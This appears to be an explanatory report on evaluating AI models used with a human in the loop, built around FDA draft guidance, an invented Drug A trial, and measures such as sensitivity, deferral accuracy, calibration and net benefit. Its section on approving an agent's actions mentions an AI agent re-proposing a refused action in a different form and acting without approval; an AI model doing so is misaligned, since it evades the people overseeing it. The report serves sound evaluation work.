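# Evaluating AI when a human is in the loop: measuring agreement with outcomes, with human judgement, and of the two together

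## What a context of use is, and what a human in the loop changes

Many AI models produce output that a person then uses to make a decision. For example, a pathologist accepts or rejects the score that a tool called AIM-NASH gives to a liver biopsy, and a judge reads a computed risk score before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. These systems have a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person acts on the model's output before the decision takes effect. Evaluating the model alone is not enough, because patients and defendants are affected by the final decision, which depends on what the person does with the output. Users can lose most of the benefit of an accurate model by ignoring it, or limit the harm from a mediocre one by noticing when it is wrong.

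*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how a company might show that an AI model deserves trust when its output serves as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft covers animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. It does not cover drug discovery, or office work such as drafting a submission, so long as that work does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

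The company has to establish the model's *credibility*, which the agency defines as trust, built up by collecting evidence, in a model's performance for one particular use. A company therefore can't establish credibility for a model in general. If it moves a well-tested model to a new use, it has to reconsider what evidence it needs, and putting a person between the model and the patient counts as a new use.

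### Drug A, and the terms it illustrates

The FDA explains its terms with a hypothetical Drug A, which causes a life-threatening reaction in some of the people who take it. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk, so for a new trial the company proposes an AI model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants with a low predicted risk go home after dosing and are monitored as outpatients, while the others stay in hospital.

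The *question of interest* is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. For Drug A, the question is which participants count as low risk and need no inpatient monitoring. This question can be stated without referring to a model, and a committee of physicians could answer it too.

The *context of use* is the specific role and scope of the model in answering that question. The role covers what the model produces and what the company does with it. Here, the model divides the participants into a low-risk and a high-risk group. The scope covers how much the decision depends on that output. In the agency's version, the model alone determines who goes home. The agency also wants a statement of whether other information will be used with the output to answer the question. If a human is in the loop, that statement is the natural place to describe what the person contributes.

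*Model influence* is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence behind the decision. *Decision consequence* is the significance of the harm a wrong decision could cause, and the agency recommends considering both the severity and the probability of that harm. Together they determine the *model risk*, the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The model risk for Drug A is high because the model's output is the only evidence used in the decision, and a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction in a place without proper treatment.

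In the agency's other example, a camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B, an injectable medicine. Wrong volumes could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But before releasing a batch, the manufacturer also independently measures the volume in a representative sample of vials. This reduces the model influence to low and the model risk to medium.

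In a footnote, the agency adds that companies should judge the decision consequence without regard to the context of use. Sending the wrong person home does the same harm whether a model or a physician made the decision. A reviewer can therefore affect only the model influence in this scheme. Whether a reviewer justifies a lower rating is contested, and this report discusses that question later.

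### What step 4 asks for

The FDA divides the assessment into seven steps. A company defines the question of interest, defines the context of use and assesses the model risk. It then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it is not, the company can bring in other evidence to lower the model influence, test more rigorously or add development data, put controls on the risk, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use.

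Step 4, the plan, contains the requests that matter most for a human in the loop. The agency asks the company to describe how well the model's predictions agree with the observed data, using test data independent of the data used to build the model. The test data could come from a different clinical trial or health care system. If the development and test data overlap, the company should explain and justify the overlap.

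The agency also asks companies to explain why they chose their evaluation method, including why it suits both the type of model and the context of use. Under the same item, it adds that if the context of use involves a human in the loop, the evaluation should include how well the person and the model perform together, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". This wording keeps the model's own performance in the evaluation and adds the team's. Because the requirement is part of the rationale, a company that tests only the model when its design includes a human reviewer has trouble justifying its method, however well the model performs.

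The higher a model's risk, the more information the agency may ask for, from very little for a low-risk model to everything on its list and more for a high-risk one.

"Observed data" can mean either outcomes or labels that experts assigned. An *observed outcome* is something that happened or that somebody measured, such as whether a participant in the Drug A trial had the reaction. In much of medicine no such outcome is available, and the test data carry expert labels instead. The *reference standard* is whatever an evaluation treats as the right answer, which may be an outcome, a measurement or an expert verdict. The agency wants companies to describe the reference method behind their test data, where relevant, and to summarise how well that method performs. If the reference standard is an expert verdict, high "agreement with observed data" shows only that the model agrees with experts.

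### Sensitivity, specificity and the confidence interval

The performance measures on the FDA list include sensitivity and specificity, which can both be computed by counting. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. As an example with invented figures, suppose the camera for Drug B is tested on 1,000 vials, of which 50 have the wrong volume. The camera flags 45 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%. It also flags 19 of the 950 good vials and passes the other 931, so its specificity is 931/950, or 98%.

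Neither number means much without the other. A camera that flagged every vial would have a sensitivity of 100% but be useless, and so would a Drug A model that kept everybody in hospital. Overall accuracy is a worse summary, because a broken camera that flagged nothing would still be right about 950 vials in 1,000. One kind of error can also do much more harm than the other. A false alarm in the Drug A trial keeps somebody in hospital for a night, but a missed case may lead to a death, so a company would reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

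The agency wants all performance estimates to come with *confidence intervals*, which show how far an estimate may be off just because the test used a limited number of cases. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. For 45 flagged vials out of 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96% (by Wilson's method, a common one for proportions). For 450 out of 500, it narrows to about 87% to 92%.

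Only the defective vials count towards sensitivity, so the manufacturer's test of 1,000 vials measures sensitivity less precisely than its size suggests. This problem is worse for a rare drug reaction. If a test includes ten true cases and all of them are flagged, the observed sensitivity is 100%, but the true sensitivity could still be around 70%.

### Adding a physician

Suppose the company running the Drug A trial changes the design so that a physician reviews every participant's case and decides who goes home. The physician sees the model's rating alongside the participant's medical history and laboratory values. This part of the example is invented. The FDA's version has no physician and stops at step 3, since the FDA holds that suitable tests depend on details no hypothetical can capture.

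Two other arrangements are easy to confuse with this one. Under full automation, as in the agency's original version, the model's output takes effect and nobody intervenes. Under monitoring, sometimes called a human *on* the loop, the output also takes effect by itself, but somebody watches and can step in. A safety officer who reads a daily list of participants already sent home is a monitor, and may well read it too late for a reaction that can strike within hours of dosing. In the new design, the physician decides before any participant leaves.

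Drug B fits none of these descriptions neatly. Staff measure a sample of vials before release, but nobody reviews the camera's result for each vial. The measurements are therefore separate evidence, and the design has no human in the loop in the sense used here. The agency puts "human in the loop" in quotation marks and does not define it, which leaves companies some room to apply it to weak arrangements.

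Under full automation, the main figure the company had to show was the model's sensitivity, the share it rates as high risk among participants who would have the reaction. Once the physician is involved, sensitivity no longer describes what happens to participants. The physician may keep in hospital someone the model wrongly rated as low risk, which is the benefit the company hopes for. But the physician may also send home someone the model rightly flagged, an error that full automation would have avoided.

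A little arithmetic makes the trade visible. Write *s* for the model's sensitivity, *k* for the share of rightly flagged participants whom the physician keeps in hospital, and *r* for the share of wrongly cleared participants whom the physician keeps in hospital anyway. Then

team sensitivity = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

and the team catches more cases than the model alone only if (1 − *s*) × *r* is larger than *s* × (1 − *k*). The better the model, the harder this becomes, because a good model leaves few misses to rescue and many correct flags to spoil. The camera for Drug B shows how hard. If an inspector reviewed every vial after the camera and wrongly cleared 5 of the 45 defective vials that it had flagged, the inspector would have to find all 5 of the vials it had missed merely to draw level.

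If a physician kept every participant in hospital, *k* and *r* would both equal 1 and the team's sensitivity would be perfect, but this would defeat the purpose of the trial's design. So the company also needs the team's specificity, calculated in the same way from final decisions.

### Three comparisons

An evaluator of the new design can make three comparisons, and each needs its own data. *Model alone* means the model's output by itself, *unaided human* means the physician without the model, and *team* means the final decision of a physician who has seen the output.

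| Comparison | Question it answers | What it takes in the Drug A trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone with observed outcome | How often does the model's rating match what happened? | Cases from an earlier trial that the developers never used |
| Model alone with human judgement | How often do model and physician give the same answer? | Physicians who rate the same cases without seeing the output |
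| Team with observed outcome | How often is the final decision right? | Physicians who decide with the output in view, on cases with a recorded outcome |

The earlier trials work well for comparing the model with outcomes, because every participant was observed for 24 hours and the company knows who had the reaction. But they contain no team decisions, because nobody had to choose whom to send home or had a model's rating to consult. To measure how the team performs, the company has to collect new decisions, either by giving physicians the old cases with the model's output or by recording what physicians do in the new trial.

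We can't infer the team's performance from the model's performance alone. By the arithmetic above, two models with the same sensitivity can end up in teams that perform very differently, depending on *k* and *r*, neither of which is a property of the model.

Agreement between the model and physicians is a poor substitute for agreement with outcomes, because they may be wrong together. If both rely on the same laboratory value, and that value is normal in some participants who go on to have the reaction, they will agree in wrongly clearing those participants. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because a model that predicts the reaction better than physicians do must sometimes disagree with them. An evaluator who scores that model against the physicians' judgement will count it as wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them.

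High agreement between the model and the unaided physician also gives only limited reassurance about the team. If the two gave the same answer in every case, the physician would presumably never change a decision, and the team would perform exactly as the model does alone. A company that cites near-perfect agreement as proof that its model is safe therefore weakens its claim that the physician's review is a safeguard against the model's errors, because a physician who nearly always agrees with the model would presumably rarely correct it. The review protects participants only when the physician overrules the model, and only if the physician is mostly right in those cases.

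The remaining comparison, between team and outcome, comes closest to what a participant would want to know, but it can't replace the others either. The evaluator can't tell from a good team result whether the model performed well or attentive physicians kept correcting its mistakes. This matters once the physicians become busier, or new ones arrive who trust the model more. To find out whether the model helped at all, the evaluator also needs the unaided physicians' results against the same outcomes.

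In step 4, the FDA explicitly asks for a comparison of predictions with observed data and, where there is a human in the loop, for the performance of the human-AI team. It does not explicitly ask for agreement between the model and human judges, but the comparison with observed data measures that agreement when the reference method is a person's judgement.

### The standing of the guidance

The FDA labels the document a draft that is not for implementation, and says that even a final version would not bind the agency or the public. The word "should" in the draft means that the agency recommends something but does not require it, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. The draft still matters in practice because the agency strongly encourages companies to discuss their model risk and their plan with its staff before carrying the plan out, and the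 draft shows what those staff are likely to ask about.

The comment period closed in April 2025, according to Henderson's trade-press survey of FDA documents, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. In mid-2026, the FDA's drug centre still called the guidance a draft on its web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. No final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Since November, new FDA pages have called AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, but FDA (2026) says the order leaves existing guidance as written.

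The timing of a final text is hard to guess. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI policy uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. Meanwhile, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the drug centre's July 2026 agenda includes a new supplement on checking the software of AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

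The request for team evaluation also appears in a second document. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly released ten short principles, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. They call for a well-defined context of use and for validation in proportion to the model risk. Under principle 8, performance assessments "evaluate the complete system including human-AI interactions", using data and metrics that suit the context of use, supported by validation of the model's predictive performance. This goes a little further than the draft guidance, because principle 8 covers the complete system from the start, while the draft calls for team evaluation only if the company has a human in the loop. As Henderson notes, these principles are not binding either.

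The regulators do not specify in either document how many physicians a company should test, what the team has to outperform, or how much a physician must see and do before the arrangement counts as a team. The FDA's list of performance metrics also seems to be written for models. The first metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well graded risk scores rank cases above non-cases. A physician who only decides whether to send a participant home or keep them in hospital produces no graded score.

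## Describing the human's part before measuring anything

The phrase "human in the loop" covers both a radiologist who studies every scan before opening the model's report and a clerk who approves two hundred outputs an hour. A good result for one tells us very little about the other. An evaluator therefore needs a written description of what the person does before measuring anything. The description should answer six questions:

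1. Which cases does the person see, and if not all of them, who or what selects them?
2. Does the person judge before seeing the output, after seeing it, or both?
3. What does the person see: a label, a probability, an explanation?
4. How much time does the person have, and what other information?
5. What may the person change? Some systems allow only "accept" or "reject", while others let the person edit the output or order another test.
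6. Whose decision takes effect when the person and the model differ?

These procedural details change the results. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three forms of advice: a recommended treatment, options to consider and options to avoid. Advice on what to avoid shifted participants' choices less than the other two did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own first estimate towards the model's. On average they moved about halfway, and they moved further under time pressure.

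People may also never see the output. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made decisions about medical emergencies against a countdown clock, and the system's recommendation appeared only after a delay. Participants answered and moved on before it appeared in 103 of the 306 instances with a correct recommendation and 31 of the 102 with an incorrect one. An evaluator who kept only the final answers would have wrongly credited or blamed the recommendation for about a third of the decisions.

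### Six designs and what to record

Most arrangements are versions of one of these designs, or combine them.

| Design | Final decision | What to record besides the case and its outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Output first: the person sees the case and the output together, then accepts or rejects the output | The person's entry | The output as it appeared on screen, the entry, the time taken |
| Human first: the person answers, sees the output and answers again | The second answer | Both answers, the output, the time at which each appeared |
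| Second reader: person and model read separately, and an arbiter settles disagreements | The shared answer, or the arbiter's where they differ | Both readings, the arbiter's ruling, whether the arbiter knew which reading was the model's |
| Sorting: the model scores all cases and people read some of them | The reader's answer, or the model's where nobody reads | The score, the threshold, who read what, later follow-up of unread cases |
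| Deferral: the model answers some cases and passes uncertain ones to a person | The model's answer on cases it keeps, the person's on the rest | The model's confidence and its answer on every case, the route each case took, human answers on a sample of kept cases |
| Agent approval: a person approves or refuses each action that an AI agent proposes | The action that runs | Each proposal, what the approver saw, the response, any actions that ran without approval |

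Every design also needs a record of the model's version, a code for the person, and whether the person could see the output. When people are randomly assigned to see the output, as in one of the evaluation designs in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), this record allows a fair comparison of decisions made with and without it. The paper also addresses the *selective labels problem*, which arises when a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. For example, a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have come back for trial. The record should mark such outcomes as unknown and not count the decision as correct.

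### Output first or human first

When a person sees the model's output first and agrees with it, the evaluator can't tell whether the output persuaded them or they would have given the same answer anyway. More logging can't solve this problem, but a human-first design can, because people give their own answer before they see the output. According to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), this design provides a baseline for people without AI support and lets researchers study initial agreement and disagreement separately. However, people who have just stated their own view may be less inclined to follow the model. As a compromise, the researchers had participants work through all the cases alone, and then again with AI support in random order. This works in a laboratory but is usually impractical in a hospital, where it would mean deciding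 each patient's treatment twice.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) also describes intermediate versions, in which the system shows a recommendation only on request, shows it only after 30 seconds, or gives an explanation with no recommendation. It reports earlier findings that people rely less on wrong recommendations when they make their own judgement first, but that experts working this way use the advice less even when the model is more accurate than they are.

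Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the model's output immediately, and eight gave provisional answers first. When the model flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output immediately reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. With so few participants, this difference is only suggestive (p = 0.07). It came mostly from findings that were not critical for the animal.

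Following the model more often did not make the radiologists much more accurate, because they also followed it when it was wrong. On findings where the researchers expected little disagreement among radiologists, the output-first group was right more often than the other group when the model was right (96% against 94%) and less often when the model was wrong (62% against 66%). Over all findings, the two groups scored 91% and 90%, and the model alone scored 94%. The reference standard was a majority vote of other radiologists, so these figures measure agreement with human judgement.

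The human-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers after seeing the model's output, so its final accuracy can't differ from its unaided accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. A clinic that adopted this arrangement would have a human in the loop, but the model would have almost no effect.

But people don't always stick to their first answer. In a trial published in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Clinicians who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after seeing the model's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed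 a modest effect. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the analysis first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

These clinicians may have revised more than the veterinary radiologists because they saw more than a flag. The system showed them the two analyses side by side, with a critique of each, and invited discussion. An evaluator who recorded only "human first" would have missed this difference in what the two groups saw.

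The trial also found a problem specific to language models. Clinicians in the human-first group pasted their own answers into the system with the case, and the model apparently used them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases, against 3% of output-first cases. To get an independent second opinion, a company should generate the output before the model receives the person's answer, and keep a copy of the model's input as proof.

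### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Having a person approve those steps is a form of output first, but one task may involve hundreds of decisions. Agents often have permission to take some actions without asking, so an evaluator who looks only at the approvals will miss those actions. After a refusal, the agent may propose a similar action in a different form, so the evaluator needs the full sequence to tell whether the refusal prevented anything.

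It also matters whether the approver saw the actual command or a one-line summary. Since each step can look harmless while the task as a whole goes wrong, the evaluator needs the final state as well as the individual responses. A high approval rate could mean a good agent or an inattentive approver, and the same ambiguity arises when measuring overrides.

### Second readers and sorting

In the agent approval, output first and human first designs, a person rules on everything put forward. In the other designs, who or what makes the final decision varies from case to case.

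Arbitration can correct an error only if either the radiologist or the model avoided it. If both miss the same tumour, their agreement becomes the final decision without arbitration. The arbiter can also overrule the reader who was right. An evaluator therefore has to count errors in agreed cases separately from errors in arbitrated cases.

Sorting saves more work, since people may read the low-risk cases once instead of twice, or not at all. Screening trials have tested such arrangements, and their results belong under team performance. When nobody reads a case, the model makes the final decision, even if the letter to the patient has a doctor's name on it. A missed case in that group goes unnoticed until the patient falls ill, so the hospital has to follow these patients up or have people read a random sample of the unread cases.

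### Deferral and its arithmetic

Sorting usually depends on how likely a case is to be serious, while deferral depends on how likely the model is to be wrong. In the simplest version of deferral, the model hands the person every case where its confidence falls below a threshold. In *learning to defer*, the system also learns where the person is strong or weak. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early statement of the idea, found that learned deferral was more accurate than rejection based on the model alone at every deferral rate. Deferral can work even if the person is no better than the model on average, as long as they are better on the cases the model hands over.

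Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard rule: defer a case when the person's probability of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer. They write the expected error of such a system as the average over all cases of

(1 − *r*) × [model wrong] + *r* × [person wrong]

where *r* is 1 for a deferred case and 0 for a kept one, and each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Only one of the two terms can count for any given case. If we replace "wrong" with "right" and write *d* for the share of cases deferred, the average becomes

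team accuracy = (1 − *d*) × model's accuracy on kept cases + *d* × human accuracy on deferred cases

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system handles 1,000 X-rays, keeping 800 and deferring the other 200 to radiologists. It gets 760 of its 800 right (95%). Radiologists reading all 1,000 without the model get 90% right, but they get only 140 of the deferred 200 right (70%), because those are the difficult ones. The combined accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%, the same as the radiologists achieve alone. The system saves 800 readings, which may be very valuable, but it doesn't improve accuracy. Using the radiologists' overall 90% for the deferred X-rays would give 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 94%, which overstates the combined accuracy by four points.

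The size of this mistake is *d* times the gap between people's average accuracy and their accuracy on deferred cases. The formula also works for sensitivity if every share and accuracy in it is calculated from true cases only.

The cases a model defers tend to be harder for people too, because a problem such as a blurred image affects both. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports this pattern in an online fact-checking experiment. People without AI help classified 68.9% of all statements correctly, but only about 64% of those on which the model was uncertain. If a system deferred 45% of the statements to unaided people, using their accuracy on all statements to estimate their accuracy on the deferred ones would overstate the team's accuracy by about two percentage points.

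The gap also depends on the routing rule. In one experiment from *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), three experts were right on 58% to 80% of the cases a learned router sent them, but on only 35% to 43% of those sent by a simpler confidence rule. A measurement of human accuracy on deferred cases therefore applies only to the people and rule it was made with, and a company that changes the threshold has to measure it again.

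The mix of deferred cases can affect how well people judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that common deferral methods pass on a disproportionate share of the rarer class. On a set of chest X-rays, systems that deferred about 10% of all images deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. The researchers also asked 226 participants to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. Participants were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of their images were smooth, but on only 62% when 90% were. The images came from the same pool, so difficulty can't explain the drop. The participants were laypeople who received no feedback, and experts may be less affected by the mix, but it is safer to test people on deferred cases in the same proportions as the system sends them.

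People's performance may also vary with the time of day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system adjusts its deferrals to the expert's recent record, but they tested it on simulated experts. In live use, such records are hard to collect because human feedback arrives late and only for some cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes both limits in its learning problem. Unless people also judge a random sample of the cases the model handles alone, the evaluator can't tell whether they would have done better than the model.

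### Five designs on one task

Deferral wastes information when the person and the model each know something that the other doesn't. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which either one alone is right half the time. However the cases are divided between them, half the answers are still right, but a predictor that combined their information would do better. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives one indication of how much is lost in practice.

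Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with eight statements under each of five designs. The researchers used GPT-4o and had calibrated its output, so that about 70% of the statements it rated as 70% likely to be true were true.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the model | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the model's probability | 72.3% |
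| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| Model decides when confident, people decide the rest without its output | 74.7% |
| Model decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The model alone would have scored 73.3%, so people who saw its probability for every statement did slightly worse than if they had copied it. In the first stage of the experiment, they lost accuracy where the model was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They did better than the model where its probability was 50%, getting 62% of those statements right. Most of the benefit therefore came from deciding whether the model or a person handled each statement. Showing people the probability on the statements deferred to them added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

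This ranking may not hold for professionals, or for tasks where people have information that the model lacks. It also depends on the model. In an updated version from August 2026, the researchers used the earlier participants' behaviour to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 86.4% alone with web access. They did not run a new human trial. The best design would still defer 13.9% of the statements to people, but it would be only about 0.4 points more accurate than the model alone. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

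### The design for Drug A

From here on, the invented Drug A trial uses the human-first design. The physician reviews each participant's case and records a provisional decision, home or hospital. After seeing the model's rating, the physician may keep that decision or change it in either direction. The physician then records a final decision, which determines where the participant goes.

The company chose this order because it records a provisional decision, a rating, a final decision and, in time, an observed outcome for each participant, so one set of participants can supply all three comparisons. One risk is that the physicians may hold to their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists did, in which case the model will change very few decisions. Another is that physicians who know a rating is about to appear may take less care over the provisional decision, which would make unaided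 physicians look worse than they are. The company can check for this by asking the same physicians to judge some cases from the earlier trials with no rating to follow.

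## Measuring agreement between predictions and observed outcomes

The company running the Drug A trial can't judge what its physicians add until it knows how well the model performs alone. The right way to compare predictions with observed outcomes depends on whether the model outputs a yes or no, a probability, or a quantity such as a volume.

### Yes/no predictions

Suppose the company tests the model on 1,000 participants from an earlier trial, whose data the developers never used. Of these, 50 had the reaction and 950 did not.

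| | Had the reaction | Had no reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rated high risk | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Model rated low risk | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 45 of the 50 participants who reacted, so its sensitivity is 90%. It cleared 760 of the 950 who did not, so its specificity is 80%. For a share *p* of *n* cases, Wilson's method gives the 95% confidence interval as

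[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, the interval for sensitivity is about 79% to 96%, the same as for the vial camera. The interval for specificity, calculated from 950 participants, is 77% to 82%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among people whose outcomes are known, but on the day of dosing a physician has only the rating and needs to know what it implies for the participant. Of the 235 participants the model flagged, 45 reacted, which gives a *positive predictive value* of 19.1%. About four in five of the people who would be kept in hospital because of a flag don't need to be there. Of the 765 participants the model cleared, 5 reacted, or 1 in 153. Under the FDA's original design, those five would have been at home when the reaction began. The 95% interval for this miss rate runs from about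 0.3% to 1.5%, so the test can't distinguish a model that misses 3 reactions in every 1,000 people it clears from one that misses 15.

Both of these figures depend on how common the reaction is. If only 10 in 1,000 participants reacted, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 9 of them and 198 participants who didn't react. The positive predictive value would fall to 4.3%. A company therefore can't assume that a predictive value from one trial will hold in another where the reaction is more or less common.

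The model classified 805 participants correctly, an overall accuracy of 80.5%. Sending everyone home would be more accurate, at 95%, but would miss all 50 reactions.

The F1 score, one of the FDA's example metrics, is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, here 0.32. It leaves out the 760 participants whom the model correctly cleared, even though they are the reason for using a model. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If we treat "no reaction" as the event to detect, the same predictions score 0.89.

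### Predicted probabilities

A high-risk or low-risk rating usually comes from applying a cut-off to a predicted probability. The probabilities contain more information than the ratings, so evaluators should test them too if they can get them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

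*Discrimination* is the extent to which a model gives higher probabilities to people who have the event than to people who don't. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a random person with the event has a higher predicted probability than a random person without it. The Drug A cohort contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one person with the event and one without, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the model ranked 42,750 pairs correctly. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

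The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. If we divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, its AUROC would still be 0.91, although no woman would have a predicted risk above 1%.

*Calibration* would reveal this error. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. To draw a calibration plot, an evaluator groups people by predicted probability, or fits a smooth curve, and plots the observed share of events against the prediction. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above it, because 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted.

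Two numbers summarise the most common errors. Both come from a regression of the outcome on the model's own prediction:

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log odds predicted by the model

The *calibration intercept* is the value of *a* when the evaluator fixes *b* at 1. If it is above zero, the predictions are too low on average. The *calibration slope* is the value of *b* when the evaluator estimates both *a* and *b*. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its predictions were too low on average but had about the right spread.

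A poor slope could be dangerous for Drug A. Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.5, and the model gives a participant a risk of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Halving the log odds means taking the square root of the odds, which gives about 1 to 10. The company would be sending home someone with a true risk of 9%.

Calibration plots need many events. Van Calster and colleagues mention early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group, and the Drug A cohort has 50. The model cleared only five of those 50, so the company could hardly tell whether the true risk for participants with a predicted risk of 0.5% was 0.5% or 1.5%.

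The *Brier score* reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better: a prediction of 10% adds 0.81 if the participant reacts and 0.01 if not. When the event is rare, even a useless model gets a low score. A model that gave everyone in the Drug A cohort the same 5% risk would score 0.0475, and a model that scored 0.040 would improve on that by only 16%.

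### Net benefit

None of these measures reflects how much worse one error is than the other. *Net benefit* does, by way of a decision threshold *t*, the risk above which a person should get the intervention:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 5% means that the company would accept up to 19 unnecessary nights in hospital for each participant who reacts there, so *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/19. If the model's ratings used that threshold, its net benefit would be

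45/1,000 − (190/1,000) × 1/19 = 0.045 − 0.010 = 0.035

Keeping everyone in hospital would score 0.050 − 0.050 = 0, and sending everyone home would also score 0. Using the model is therefore as good as catching 35 reactions per 1,000 participants with no unnecessary nights in hospital.

But a life-threatening reaction may be far worse than 19 unnecessary nights in hospital. Compared with keeping everyone in hospital, the model saves 760 unnecessary nights and misses 5 reactions, so using it is better only if a missed reaction is less bad than 152 unnecessary nights. Because the miss rate is so uncertain, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 65 to 360 nights. Statistical analysis can't determine whether this exchange is acceptable. The choice would be easier if a physician could catch some of the five missed reactions without keeping many more people in hospital.

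A high AUROC does not guarantee much net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, but by the same formula, giving every woman the more extensive surgery would have scored 0.43. Cancer was so common in this group, and missing it so harmful, that it would have been hard for any model to do much better than giving everyone that surgery.

### What to report, and where experts disagree

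The published version of the review by Van Calster's team, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), calls four items essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of predicted probabilities for people with and without the event.

The reviewers judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be *proper*, meaning that no model has a better expected score than one with the correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or weigh errors by their consequences. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria, and accuracy is improper at most thresholds that matter in medicine. For example, when the team corrected the calibration of the ADNEX model, its sensitivity improved, but summary measures such as accuracy and F1 became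 markedly worse.

The FDA's list of example metrics includes F1 but not calibration plots or net benefit. The list only gives examples, so a company can add both, and it would have good reason to in the Drug A trial.

Some researchers consider the AUROC misleading for rare events, because a model can score well even if most of its alarms are false. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC was never meant to measure the consequences of errors, and that the alternative ignores true negatives and changes with the frequency of the event. Their argument is stronger for Drug A, where each true negative is a participant who can safely go home. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where the number of true negatives is not well defined.

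They also object to fixed minimums, such as a rule that a model must catch 90% of cases, because the cut-off needed to meet such a rule could vary greatly between populations. A minimum is easier to write into a protocol than a decision about how many nights in hospital count as much as one reaction, but a company that sets a minimum is also making that decision and may not realise what number it has chosen.

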